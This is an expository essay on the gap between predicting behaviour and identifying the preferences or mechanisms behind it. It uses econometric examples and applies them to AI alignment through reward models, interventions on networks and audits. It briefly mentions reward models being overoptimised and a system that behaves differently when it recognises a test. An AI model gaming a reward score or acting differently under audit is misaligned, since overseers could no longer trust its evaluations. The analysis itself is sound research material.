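# Prediction versus Identification in AI Alignment

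## Fitting data and finding what produced it

Prediction and identification are two different goals in fitting a model to data. A model predicts well if its forecasts match observations that were not used to fit it. A quantity inside the model, such as a person's preference or belief, is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. The distinction comes from econometrics, and it matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In much alignment work, researchers fit a model to behaviour (people's choices, their ratings of a chatbot's answers, a network's outputs on a test) and then treat part of the fitted model as the real preference, belief or mechanism behind that behaviour, which accurate predictions alone do not justify.

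### One offer, two motives

The ultimatum game, a standard experiment in economics, gives a small example. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they value fairness. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) showed that a selfish proposer would also offer half if they believed the responder would refuse less.

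Suppose the proposer believes that an offer of $c$ dollars has a chance $c/(10-c)$ of acceptance if $c$ is below 5, and that any offer of 5 dollars or more is certain to be accepted. A selfish proposer cares only about the money kept. An offer of 3 dollars has an expected value of 7 × 3/7 = 3, an offer of 5 is worth 5, and an offer of 6 is worth 4, so the selfish proposer offers 5. A fair-minded proposer, in Manski's version, values the product of the two players' payoffs. For this proposer, the same three offers have expected values of 9, 25 and 24, so the fair-minded proposer also offers 5.

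A researcher could watch these two proposers play a thousand rounds, predict every offer correctly, and still not know which of them was selfish. If the rules changed so that the responder had to accept, the selfish proposer would offer nothing, while the fair-minded one would still offer half. Their behavior under the changed rules is a counterfactual, meaning what would happen under conditions different from those in which the data were collected. Hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they imply exactly the same distribution of the data being collected. This equivalence depends on which data are collected, since a single round of the altered game would distinguish the two motives.

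Manski combines the two motives with three possible beliefs about acceptance, which makes six types of proposer. Four of them offer half. One selfish type, who thinks even a tiny offer has about a 50% chance of being accepted, offers a quarter, and one fair-minded type, who thinks only an offer of the whole sum is sure to be accepted, offers two thirds. A researcher who sees even splits and trusts the list of six can rule out these two types. The remaining four make up the identified set, which is all the hypotheses that remain compatible with unlimited data of the given kind.

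Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the term, tests for identification by asking whether we would know the quantity if we knew the whole population from which the data come. This question comes before estimation, because no estimator can converge on the true value if the population does not determine it. The same data can identify the answer to one question but not another. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls a query about a mechanism identified when every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the assumptions gives the same answer. All four remaining proposers give the same answer about the next offer under these rules, so the data are good enough to predict it, but their answers differ for the game with forced acceptance.

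### Three ways to be wrong

Non-identification is only one reason a fitted model can misrepresent the process that produced the data, and it is easy to confuse with two others.

A flexible model may memorise chance patterns in a small sample. A larger sample reduces this problem. To check for it, researchers set part of the data aside and measure held-out accuracy, which is how often the fitted model predicts correctly on data from the same source that it was not fitted to. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes this practice as essential for neural networks and other flexible algorithms.

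Misspecification is a false assumption about how the data depend on the quantity being inferred. For example, economists who study why young people stay in education have to assume something about the earnings those people expect. Manski found that if young people ignore their own ability when they form these expectations, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that young people do not care about the returns to schooling. More data would make the researcher's estimate more precise without correcting the error. Misspecification sometimes shows up as poor fit. In one of Liang's examples, a model describes a person's attitude to gambles with a single number for risk aversion. If people also misjudge probabilities, the model will fail to predict some of their choices, and a flexible algorithm trained on enough of the same data can reveal the poor fit.

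When a model is not identified, several answers remain possible even if every assumption is true and the sample is unlimited. Lewbel gives the model $Y = (X-\theta)^2 + e$, where the error $e$ is known only to average zero. If $X$ also averages zero and the average of $Y$ exceeds the average of $X^2$ by 9, then $\theta$ is either 3 or −3. No amount of data can determine which, though knowing the sign of $\theta$ would settle it. Noise does not remove this kind of ambiguity. McCormick proves that one can re-describe the hidden variables behind a set of measurements, adjust the assumed measurement process to compensate, and get exactly the same distribution of data.

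Held-out accuracy offers no protection here, because observationally equivalent hypotheses make the same predictions on the held-out data too.

A different kind of data or a further assumption can help. Economists commonly assume that people have rational expectations, meaning that they know the true odds, which leaves preferences as the only unknown. In the ultimatum game, fixing the proposer's belief would separate the two motives under two of Manski's three beliefs. Under the third, the one in the worked example, both motives still lead to an offer of half. Manski finds the assumption of rational expectations often implausible, since ordinary people face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them. If the assumption is false, the researcher's model is misspecified instead of unidentified, and the result looks more definite without being more reliable. Manski prefers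 to collect new data by asking people what probabilities they have in mind.

### Summarising behaviour or explaining it

Economists use reduced-form models to summarise behaviour, and structural models to try to recover the preferences and beliefs that generate it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) draw a parallel with machine learning, where imitation learning copies a policy (a rule giving the probability of each action in each state), while inverse reinforcement learning searches for the rewards that would make the policy sensible.

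In a simple market model, supply is $Q = aP$ and demand is $Q = bP + cZ$, where $Q$ is quantity, $P$ is price and $Z$ is buyers' income, each measured as a deviation from its average and with random shocks left out. Suppose that when income rises by one unit, price rises by 2 and quantity by 6. Those two numbers are the reduced form, and they are enough to forecast price and quantity from income. They also determine part of the structure. Income shifts only the demand curve, so the market moves along the supply curve, and $a = 6/2 = 3$. They don't determine the demand curve, because $b = -1$ with $c = 8$ reproduces both numbers, and so does $b = -2$ with $c = 10$. Lewbel shows that this ambiguity remains when the shocks are included.

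Suppose the government puts a tax of one unit on each sale. Solving the equations again shows that quantity falls by 0.75 if $b = -1$ and by 1.2 if $b = -2$, even though the two models make the same forecasts from income.

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for a reduced-form model to estimate the effect of changing it. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and used these to compute what would happen under different taxes. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher petrol tax would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

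Such a calculation relies on preferences staying the same when the tax changes. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, writes that a structural relationship originally meant one that stays the same under a given class of public-policy interventions. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that structural models predict the effects of policy changes better than reduced-form models do. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates this argument, known as the Lucas critique, for machine learning. A model that has learned people's preferences and the available technology can be solved again under a new policy, whereas a black box fitted under the old policy is biased once the policy changes. The argument holds only if preferences and technology stay the same.

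There is some evidence that structure is useful in practice. In tests on choices between gambles that Liang reviews, black-box algorithms beat economic models within a domain but did worse when transferred to another. The economic models did better specifically when the new domain contained different gambles. In the zebrafish brain simulations in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), unconstrained models were close to perfectly accurate on familiar data but failed completely when the stimulus changed.

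Structural estimates also have a poor record. Heckman recounts labour-supply estimates that were "sometimes absurd", and a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde that many economists took as proof that structural methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. Heckman replies that such comparisons often did not check the models against data from before the programme, and that models which pass this check come close to the experimental result. Even so, a structural model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, which a good fit may not test. Liang cites a measure of how much a model rules out. A model that can fit any pattern scores 0, and one that fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline scores 1. A popular version of prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice, scores 0.28 on gambles with two outcomes, so its good fit to such gambles could reflect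 its flexibility.

### Would the right model win?

Researchers can use a model recovery test to check in advance whether a comparison of models can find the right one. They generate artificial data from a known model, fit all the candidates to those data, and see whether the known model predicts best. A simpler version is to generate data with known parameter values and check that the fitting procedure recovers them. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends doing this before interpreting any fitted parameter values.

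Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a very large recovery test to find out whether the neural network that best predicts human similarity judgements is also the one that represents images most as people do. In the human experiment, people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted each of 20 vision networks, which varied in design and training, to 4.5 million of these judgements. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, which is then multiplied by a matrix adjusted to fit the judgements. The two images whose resulting lists are most similar form a pair, and the third is the predicted odd one out. The matrix has roughly 260,000 to 17 million weights, depending on the network, which makes the fit very flexible.

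On the real human data, several fitted networks came close to the limit set by human inconsistency, and none was significantly better than all the others. The top two were a network trained to match images with captions (59.6%) and one trained to sort images into categories (59.3%).

For the recovery test, Avitan and Golan used each fitted network in turn to simulate human answers to new triplets of images. They tuned the network's randomness to match that of people, who agree with the majority of other participants 67.8% of the time. They then refitted the matrices of all 20 networks from scratch to these answers, including the network that generated them, and used each network to predict the choices on held-out images. They did this for 30 random draws of images per generating network, or 600 simulations, at each of 18 data sizes from 50 to 4.2 million training trials.

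The true network ranked first in fewer than 20% of simulations with thousands of trials, and in fewer than half with about 100,000. The rate then levelled off and was still below 80% at 4.2 million trials, which is about as much data as the real experiment provides. Chance is 5%, so the comparison is informative, but its errors were systematic. OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had generated.

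Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan gave every network the same number of adjustable weights, which otherwise differs between networks. Their regression analysis points to two other factors. The first is how far fitting shifts a network's geometry, the pattern of distances between its representations of the images. Fitting pulls all the networks towards the human pattern, and those that have to move furthest generate data that rival networks predict relatively well. The second is effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary after fitting. Networks with higher effective dimensionality were harder to recover. These correlations across 20 networks suggest possible causes but do not establish them.

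Less flexible fitting makes the true network easier to recover but lowers accuracy. The 20 networks average about 43% on the human judgements without a fitted matrix, compared with 55% with the full one (guessing gives 33%). A researcher who chose the method by predictive accuracy alone would pick the full matrix, which makes the true network hardest to recover.

The plateau shows that, over the range tested, more trials of the same kind had largely stopped separating the networks, though it does not prove that any two of them are observationally equivalent. The true model was always among the candidates, which made the test easier than a study of real people, where it never is. With ten more candidate networks, recovery levelled off near 70%. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the networks disagree, which amounts to collecting a different kind of data.

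How much this matters depends on how people use the fitted quantity. In AI alignment, they use it mainly for optimisation, intervention and auditing. In optimisation, a developer might train a chatbot to raise a score fitted to human ratings, which pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike any that people rated. In intervention, a researcher changes a supposed cause inside a network and expects the behaviour to change accordingly. In auditing, someone relies on the fitted quantity as evidence that a system can be trusted, often in situations that nobody has tested.

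## When predicting is enough for the purpose

Several hypotheses can fit the same data and still give one answer to the question that matters for a decision. Let $h$ stand for a hypothesis about what produced the data, $D(h)$ for the distribution of data that $h$ implies, and $U(h)$ for the answer that $h$ gives to the question. The data suffice for the use if, for every pair of hypotheses under consideration,

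$$D(h) = D(h') \;\Rightarrow\; U(h) = U(h').$$

An answer is identified for a given use if any two hypotheses that imply the same data also give the same answer, even if they differ in every other respect. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) sets up the problem the same way, with one map from models to what a researcher can observe and another to what the researcher wants to know. Joar Skalse and co-authors have worked out a version for reward functions, which specify the immediate value of each action in each state to an agent.

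The condition always holds when the question is what the next observation from the same source will be, because $D(h)$ contains the answer. For the question of which hypothesis is true, it holds only when no two hypotheses imply the same data. Most uses fall between these two cases.

The GED is a test that certifies Americans who left high school early as equivalent to graduates. Heckman and Urzua (2009), in *Comparing IV With Structural Models*, point out that it attracts both people who would otherwise have remained dropouts and people who would otherwise have graduated. In a hypothetical example, a state cuts the test fee, and 1,000 more people take the test and earn an average of $1 an hour more than they would have without it. Under hypothesis A, 500 people come from each group and everyone gains $1. Under hypothesis B, the 500 dropouts gain $4 each and the 500 would-be graduates lose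 $2 each, which also averages to a $1 gain.

An identical state wants to know how much the same fee cut would add to total wages. Under both hypotheses, the answer is $1,000 an hour. Another proposal is to bar pupils who are still in school from taking the test. Under A, this would cost those 500 pupils $1 an hour each, and under B it would save them $2. The average gain is enough to predict the effect of the fee cut but not of the ban. Heckman and Urzua show that an economist can estimate the average from changes that draw people towards the test without otherwise affecting wages. Estimating each group's gain separately requires a model of how people choose among the options, and therefore more assumptions.

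### Marschak's Maxim

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that how much a researcher needs to know depends on the decision. Heckman calls this Marschak's Maxim: answering many public policy questions requires knowing only certain combinations of a model's parameters, which are often easier to identify than the individual parameters.

Marschak's main example, as Heckman recounts it, was a tax on a good that had never been taxed. Without an earlier case to learn from, an economist has to estimate the supply and demand curves, add the tax as a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive, and solve for the new price and quantity. Other questions can be answered with less information. The demand curve alone is enough to calculate how an externally fixed price would affect consumers' welfare, and some decisions depend only on the ratio of two parameters.

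In the market model from the previous section, a government planning to give buyers cash can predict the effect on price without knowing $b$ or $c$, the responses of demand to price and to income, provided buyers spend the grant like other income. The prediction needs only the ratio $c/(a-b)$, which is how much price rises when income rises by one unit, where $a = 3$ is the response of supply to price. Although $b = -1$ with $c = 8$ and $b = -2$ with $c = 10$ fit the data equally well, the ratio is 2 in both cases (8/4 and 10/5).

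The right combination can predict the effect of a change that has never occurred. Heckman cites work by Cameron and Taber on college attendance. If students enrol when the expected gain in earnings exceeds the cost, their choice depends only on the difference between the two. The response to a $1,000 cut in tuition therefore predicts the response to a $1,000 rise in the expected gain, even if that gain has never varied.

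Sometimes the data determine a quantity only up to scale. *A System Approach to Structural Identification of Production Functions with Multi-Dimensional Productivity* (2023) considers firms that can charge more than their costs. The data may not determine the overall level of these firms' markups, but may still be informative about how markups vary across firms, which is often what economists want to know.

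A current version of the maxim concerns interest rates. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) treats the estimated effects of past policy shocks as "sufficient statistics", meaning that a central bank could use them to choose its policy without a full model of the economy. This works only if some combination of the shocks can produce any path of interest rates the bank might want. But economists can estimate the effects of only a few kinds of shock, mainly temporary changes in rates.

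### When a forecast settles the decision

Some decisions require only a forecast. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs to know how likely rain is, with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, who needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

Let $\pi(X, Y)$ be the payoff from taking action $X$ when the outcome is $Y$. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

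$$\frac{d\pi}{dX} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}.$$

The first term is the direct benefit of the action, which depends on the outcome and so requires a prediction. The second is the benefit from changing the outcome, which requires knowledge of causes. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because an umbrella does not affect the rain. A rain dance can help only by making rain, so its first term is zero.

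Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who soon dies of something else. They fitted a model to the insurance claims of 65,395 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery. They tested it on 32,695 others. In that period, 4.2% of all the patients died, compared with 24% of the tenth that the model ranked as riskiest. In a simulation for the whole of Medicare, giving this tenth's operations to eligible patients at lower risk avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year. It also postponed surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year.

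A forecast that a patient is likely to die can be useful without explaining why, but the decision about surgery still rests on assumptions about causes and benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. They also checked whether the patients at highest risk of death had the most to gain from surgery, and found that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, varied little with risk. The simulation also assumes that a model fitted to people who had surgery applies to people who did not, though doctors may have passed over the second group for reasons that the claims do not record.

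This last difficulty is worse in decisions about bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used machine learning to predict which defendants would commit crimes if judges released them before trial. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A model could be accurate for the defendants judges released but wrong about those they jailed, whom a more lenient rule would affect. The paper concludes that turning predictions into better decisions also requires specifying the payoffs clearly and estimating without bias what would have happened under different decisions.

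### When the use changes the behaviour

In the umbrella case, the weather does not respond to the forecast. The Lucas critique applies when people change their behavior in response to how a model is used. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas accepted that the large economic models of the 1970s made good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence they could predict the effects of a new policy.

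In one of his examples, households spend a fixed share of the steady income they expect over the long run, which they estimate from a weighted average of past incomes. The weights depend on how income has fluctuated. If most changes have been temporary, for example, households give little weight to their latest income. An economist who estimates these weights from past data will predict spending well.

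Now the government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income. People who understand the announcement raise their spending immediately by the full amount. The fitted equation treats the supplement as one more change that may not last, so it predicts a gradual rise. After $n$ years, the predicted share of the true increase is

$$(1-\beta) + \beta(1-\lambda^n),$$

where $\beta$ is the factor by which people discount next year's income and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the weights on past incomes decline. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the equation predicts 43% of the increase in the first year and 66% in the second. While income follows its old pattern, people with fixed spending habits and people who look ahead produce the same data. Their behaviour differs once the government makes its announcement.

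The error can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of an investment tax credit as if firms expected it to be permanent. But governments often use such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy sooner. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. In his simple model, introducing the credit raised the amount of capital firms wanted about 4.5 times as much as the standard calculation implied. He noted that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller if the model allowed for delays in investment.

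Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a policy that follows a stable and well-understood rule, because they could work out what people would expect. He saw no reason to hope for accurate predictions about improvised policies. In a 1999 review, Heckman described the evidence that policy changes had shifted the parameters of fitted economic models as "at best mixed", although the supply shocks of the 1970s had certainly shifted them. The critique gives a reason to check whether a new policy will change people's behaviour, but it does not show that every new policy will.

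### Optimising, intervening and auditing

Optimisation makes the condition harder to meet because it searches for extreme cases. Suppose people have rated a chatbot's answers of up to 300 words and, within that range, prefer longer ones. Beyond 300 words, approval might keep rising or it might fall. Both hypotheses fit the ratings equally well, but the best answer is as long as possible under the first and 300 words long under the second. Marschak faced the same problem because his tax could push prices outside their historical range, and he avoided it by assuming linear supply and demand curves. If long answers were rare in the data rather than absent, unlimited data would settle the question. But a real sample contains few of them, and a search for the highest score tends to find answers that the model overrates. Reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons to score a language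 model's outputs, have this weakness when developers optimise against them.

Intervening can break a correlation that is safe to use for forecasting. People carrying umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but handing out umbrellas will not make it rain. In a neural network, two internal features might always be active together while only one of them affects the output. Either feature predicts the output perfectly, so a researcher who only observes the network cannot tell which one matters. The output changes only if the researcher suppresses the feature that affects it. Heckman explains that the same difficulty arises in markets, because a price in equilibrium changes only when something else shifts supply or demand.

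An auditor usually wants to know about conditions that nobody has observed. Heckman distinguishes between evaluating a policy where a government has tried it, predicting its effects somewhere else, and predicting the effects of a policy that no government has tried. An auditor who vouches for an AI system before its release faces the second or third problem. To solve the third, Marschak needed a link between the new policy and something that had already varied. He could treat a tax as a rise in the price buyers pay, and prices had changed before. Heckman observes that no such link would exist if a government began to set taxes at random in an economy that had never had uncertainty. An auditor who has only seen a system perform short, supervised tasks likewise needs a reason to think the same things will drive its behaviour in long, unsupervised ones. If the system can tell a test from real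 use, the audit may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

### Deciding when several answers remain

When the condition fails, a researcher can calculate the range of answers in the identified set. In the market model, a tax of one unit on each sale changes the quantity sold by $ab/(a-b)$. If $a = 3$ and $b$ is known only to be negative, sales fall by between 0 and 3 units. If other evidence places $b$ between −2 and −1, they fall by between 0.75 and 1.2 units.

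A range of possible effects can be enough to make a decision. If the tax is worthwhile whenever it cuts sales by at least half a unit, every value between 0.75 and 1.2 supports it. We can then decide whether to adopt the tax without identifying the exact size of its effect. Heckman makes the same point about testing whether an effect exists, which requires only that the range exclude zero.

If the range includes both good and bad results, the decision depends on how much risk the policymaker will accept. Suppose each one-unit fall in sales is worth 1 (because the product pollutes, for example) and the tax costs 0.95 to administer. The net result is then between −0.2 and +0.25. A policymaker who wants the best worst case will reject the tax, since doing nothing guarantees zero. One who wants to minimise the largest possible regret will adopt it, since adopting it could lose at most 0.2, while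 rejecting it could miss a gain of up to 0.25. Both rules are reasonable, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

Another assumption would narrow the range, but we may not be able to test it with the same data. Heckman stresses that data of that kind cannot provide evidence against an assumption that is only just strong enough to identify a quantity. Different such assumptions fit the data equally well but lead to different conclusions.

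New data are a better remedy if they distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. In the market model, a poor harvest that shifts only the supply curve would reveal the slope of demand. If the price rises by 1 and sales fall by 2, $b$ is −2. An extra variable doesn't help if it has the same effects as one already in the data. *A Note on the Identification Step* (2026) finds this fault in a method for predicting the effects of monetary policy. The method's example uses last period's interest rate and the current policy shock as separate sources of information. Both affect the economy only through their combined influence on the central bank's rule, so assuming that other equations exclude one is the same as assuming that they exclude the other.

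People may also prevent themselves from getting the data they need. *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies* describes policymakers who choose a policy because of a mistaken belief and then see only that policy's results, which are consistent with the belief. Trying another policy could expose the mistake, but large social experiments can be very costly, and the results of small ones may not apply elsewhere.

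### Differences that no data could show

Two hypotheses can match on the data collected without matching on all possible data. The selfish and fair-minded proposers in the ultimatum game are an example, and most of the ambiguities that trouble economists are of this kind. The objection that two hypotheses do not really differ if no data could ever distinguish them overlooks this distinction.

The objection is much stronger when two hypotheses agree on every possible observation under any conditions, because choosing between them then can't change any prediction. For example, if someone chooses between gambles by their expected utility, doubling all the utilities changes none of the choices, so a researcher who wants to predict those choices can ignore the difference.

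Data that is possible to collect may still arrive too late for a decision. The effects of a new tax will eventually show which demand curve was right, but the government has to decide before it sees them. When a decision is irreversible, a difference between models that shows up only afterward still matters to the person deciding.

Even a perfect experiment may also leave some questions open. Heckman notes that researchers can observe a person with a treatment or without it, but never both. Suppose that in a very large randomised trial, half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. A blood marker that predicted who would benefit could reveal the second possibility, but there may be no such marker. The difference doesn't matter to a health service that counts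 only recoveries, but it does to a doctor who thinks it worse to harm a patient than to leave one uncured.

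## What choices reveal about preferences and welfare

A government that wants to know whether a tax or subsidy leaves people better off can rarely measure their satisfaction, but it can see what they buy. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed treating a person's purchase of one option when another was available as evidence that they prefer the first. Economists have since worked out what such evidence can establish. Social media companies rely on the same idea when they rank posts by clicks.

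### Two budgets and two utilities

Suppose a researcher has a list of a shopper's purchases and the prices at the time. If another bundle would have cost no more than the one the shopper bought, the shopper must like the purchased bundle at least as much. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, the shopper must like the purchased one more, since the money saved could have bought a little extra of everything. The researcher can link these comparisons into chains. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if no chain that returns to its starting point includes a strict comparison.

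Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a continuous, increasing utility function can explain all the purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP (as stated in Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*). When the purchases satisfy GARP, usually many different utility functions can explain them.

For example, a shopper has $12 to spend on rice and beans. In the first week, rice costs $2 a unit and beans cost $1, and the shopper buys 3 units of rice and 6 of beans. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys 6 of rice and 3 of beans. Each purchase would have cost $15 in the other week, so neither reveals anything about the other, and GARP holds. Let $r$ and $b$ be the quantities of rice and beans, and consider two utility functions:

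$$U_1 = \min(2r+b,\; r+2b+2), \qquad U_2 = \min(2r+b+2,\; r+2b).$$

A bundle costs $2r+b$ in the first week, so $U_1$ cannot exceed 12, and the shopper's purchase reaches 12. In the second week a bundle costs $r+2b$, so $U_1$ cannot exceed 14, and the purchase reaches 14. The same check on $U_2$ gives 14 in the first week and 12 in the second, so both functions explain both purchases. Some other bundles tie with the purchases, which Afriat's theorem allows. But the shopper was better off in the second week according to $U_1$, and in the first week according to $U_2$. The data therefore don't determine whether the change in prices helped the shopper.

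They do settle some other comparisons. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2022) works out when every increasing and concave utility function that fits the data ranks one bundle above another. Concavity implies that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. In both weeks the shopper could have bought 5 units of rice and 1 of beans for less than $12, but did not. A bundle with 4.5 units of each lies halfway between the two purchases, so every such utility function ranks it above the rejected bundle, even though the shopper could not have afforded it in either week. This conclusion depends on concavity, which purchases of this kind cannot test. Even with that assumption, the paper describes the ranking as typically "highly incomplete".

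### More choices and better fit

More data help only if the researcher limits the kinds of preference they consider. In Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, an experimenter offers someone pairs of options and records which one they pick. A person who is indifferent between all the options could make any set of choices, so no amount of data can rule out that they are indifferent.

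The paper excludes it with a condition called local strictness, which requires that whenever one option is at least as good as another, there are options very close to each of them for which the preference is strict. Given this condition and some technical assumptions, every preference that fits the data converges on the true one as the choices come to cover the whole range of options. The result also holds when the person makes mistakes, provided they pick the better option more than half the time in every pair. The experimenter can then look for the preference that disagrees with the fewest choices, without knowing how often the person makes mistakes.

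Random slips average out in this way, but consistent mistakes do not. If someone usually picks the worse option in certain pairs, perhaps because of a systematic error in planning, more data will only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking.

Real shoppers often violate GARP, so economists use indices to measure how far their purchases depart from it. The Afriat index measures the share of the budget that the shopper appears to waste, and the Houtman–Maks index counts the purchases a researcher would have to discard to restore consistency. Chen and colleagues prove that no index can both give a perfect score only to consistent data (accuracy) and change only slightly when the data change slightly (continuity).

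In an example from Chen and colleagues, a shopper buys 4 units each of rice and beans one week, then 2 of rice and 5 of beans the next week, when prices have changed. The first purchase cost $12, and the second would have cost $9 at the first week's prices. The second purchase also cost $12, as the first would have at the second week's prices. These purchases violate GARP. If the shopper had instead bought 3.997 units of rice and 4.007 of beans in the first week, that purchase would have cost $12.01 at the second week's prices, slightly more than the shopper spent that week, and there would be no violation. The Afriat index gives both sets of purchases a perfect score, while the Houtman–Maks index is 0 for one set and 1 for the other. Chen and colleagues see no principled way to decide which kind of index is better.

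A perfect score on an accurate index shows only that some utility function fits, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ would both fit. When the purchases violate GARP, there may be no best-fitting function, because under most standard measures another function can always fit slightly better. Chen and colleagues suggest ranking one bundle above another if every function that fits well enough ranks them that way. They used this rule to calculate how much more of other drinks American households would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda. Three measures of fit gave broadly similar answers, so answering this question did not require singling out one utility function.

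### Options that people do not notice

All these results assume that people consider every option available to them. Someone who books a hotel from the first page of search results may never see the one they would like best. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how the same choices can come from conflicting preferences when people overlook options. In this version of the paper's example, a traveller chooses among three hotels.

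| Hotels available | Choice | Hotels noticed if the traveller ranks C first, then A, then B | Hotels noticed if the traveller ranks A first, then B, then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A, B | A, B, C |
| A, B | A | A, B | A, B |
| B, C | B | B | B, C |
| A, C | C | A, C | C |

Under the first ranking, C is the traveller's favourite, but they overlook it in two of the searches. Under the second, C is their least favourite, and they book it only when they miss A. A travel agent deciding whether to recommend C would get opposite answers from the two rankings.

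Both rankings put A above B, and Masatlioglu and colleagues can infer this much by assuming only that removing an option the traveller has not noticed does not change what they notice. The traveller picks A when all three hotels are available but switches to C when B is removed. This could happen only if they had noticed B, so they must have preferred A to B. The method depends on such reversals. If the choices were perfectly consistent, we could not tell whether the traveller had compared every hotel or looked only at the one they booked.

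This is a serious limitation in practice. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2023) applied the model to experimental data and could not recover any preferences for 63% of the subjects. Adding the assumption that people consider at least two options before choosing revealed an average of 9 out of 45 possible comparisons per subject, about a third of what could have been recovered under full attention. More than 99% of the subjects who fitted the original model also fitted the stricter one. The assumption is plausible, but it rules out so little of the observed behaviour that the good fit is only weak evidence for it.

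### Judging welfare without a model of the chooser

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a welfare criterion that requires no theory of how people choose. It ranks one option above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice depends on circumstances that should not matter, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision, the criterion leaves the two options unranked.

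The criterion's rankings cannot form a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A. A person offered all three would have to choose one, but whichever they chose, a higher-ranked option would be available, which the criterion rules out. This argument requires knowing what the person would choose from every finite set of options. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs.

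This caution leaves some comparisons unresolved. Imagine someone who picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Under the criterion, buying nothing might be best for them, because they chose it from the full range, but strawberry might also be best, because they chose it whenever the decision was simple.

Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, measured how much ambiguity this leaves in 102 students' choices between payment plans and in ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. About half the students and all the households made inconsistent choices. For these people, the criterion still left an average of about 1.3 acceptable options in each choice set.

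This shows that the criterion usually gives a definite answer, but the answer may still be wrong. In the hotel example, it ranks B above C because the traveller never books C when B is available. That ranking is wrong if the traveller likes C best but has overlooked it.

Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which the error can be detected from the choices themselves. A supermarket has four products, X, Y, Z and T, and a customer who visits only the first aisle. The shop never puts X in the same aisle as Y, and always puts Y in the first aisle when Y is in stock. The customer therefore never buys X when Y is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks Y above X.

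The customer buys Z when everything is in stock. When Y sells out, they switch to X, so they had noticed Y and preferred Z to it. When Z also sells out, they switch to T, so they had noticed Z and preferred X to it. X is therefore better than Z, which is better than Y. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices made in confusing conditions, but this customer's purchases look ordinary to anyone who doesn't know how the aisles affect what the customer notices.

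### Using prices to measure a loss

Changes in price can provide information that changes in the available options do not. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, considers people who can buy one good or go without it. They all have the same income and preferences, but each notices the good only if its price is below a personal threshold. Patel proves that purchases at different prices determine how much a price rise hurts people, provided that some of them notice the good at every price. This works because the lowest price at which nobody buys is then what the good is worth to each person. If nobody notices the good at every price, the data only narrow the range of possible losses.

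Suppose nobody buys at $10 or more, and raising the price from $4 to $6 cuts the share of people who buy from 60% to 40%. The 40% who still buy lose $2 each. The 20% who stop buying do so because they no longer notice the good, which is worth $10 to them. They used to get it for $4, so they lose $6 each. The average loss across the population is $2.

An economist might instead use the standard random utility model, in which everyone pays attention but people value the good differently. In that model, the 20% who stopped buying must have valued the good at between $4 and $6, so they lose at most $2 each, and the average loss is between $0.80 and $1.20. Patel shows that the attention model can fit any data that a common version of the random utility model can fit, but implies larger losses from a price rise. So price variation identifies the loss only if we already know that limited attention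 is the right explanation.

### What a utility function describes

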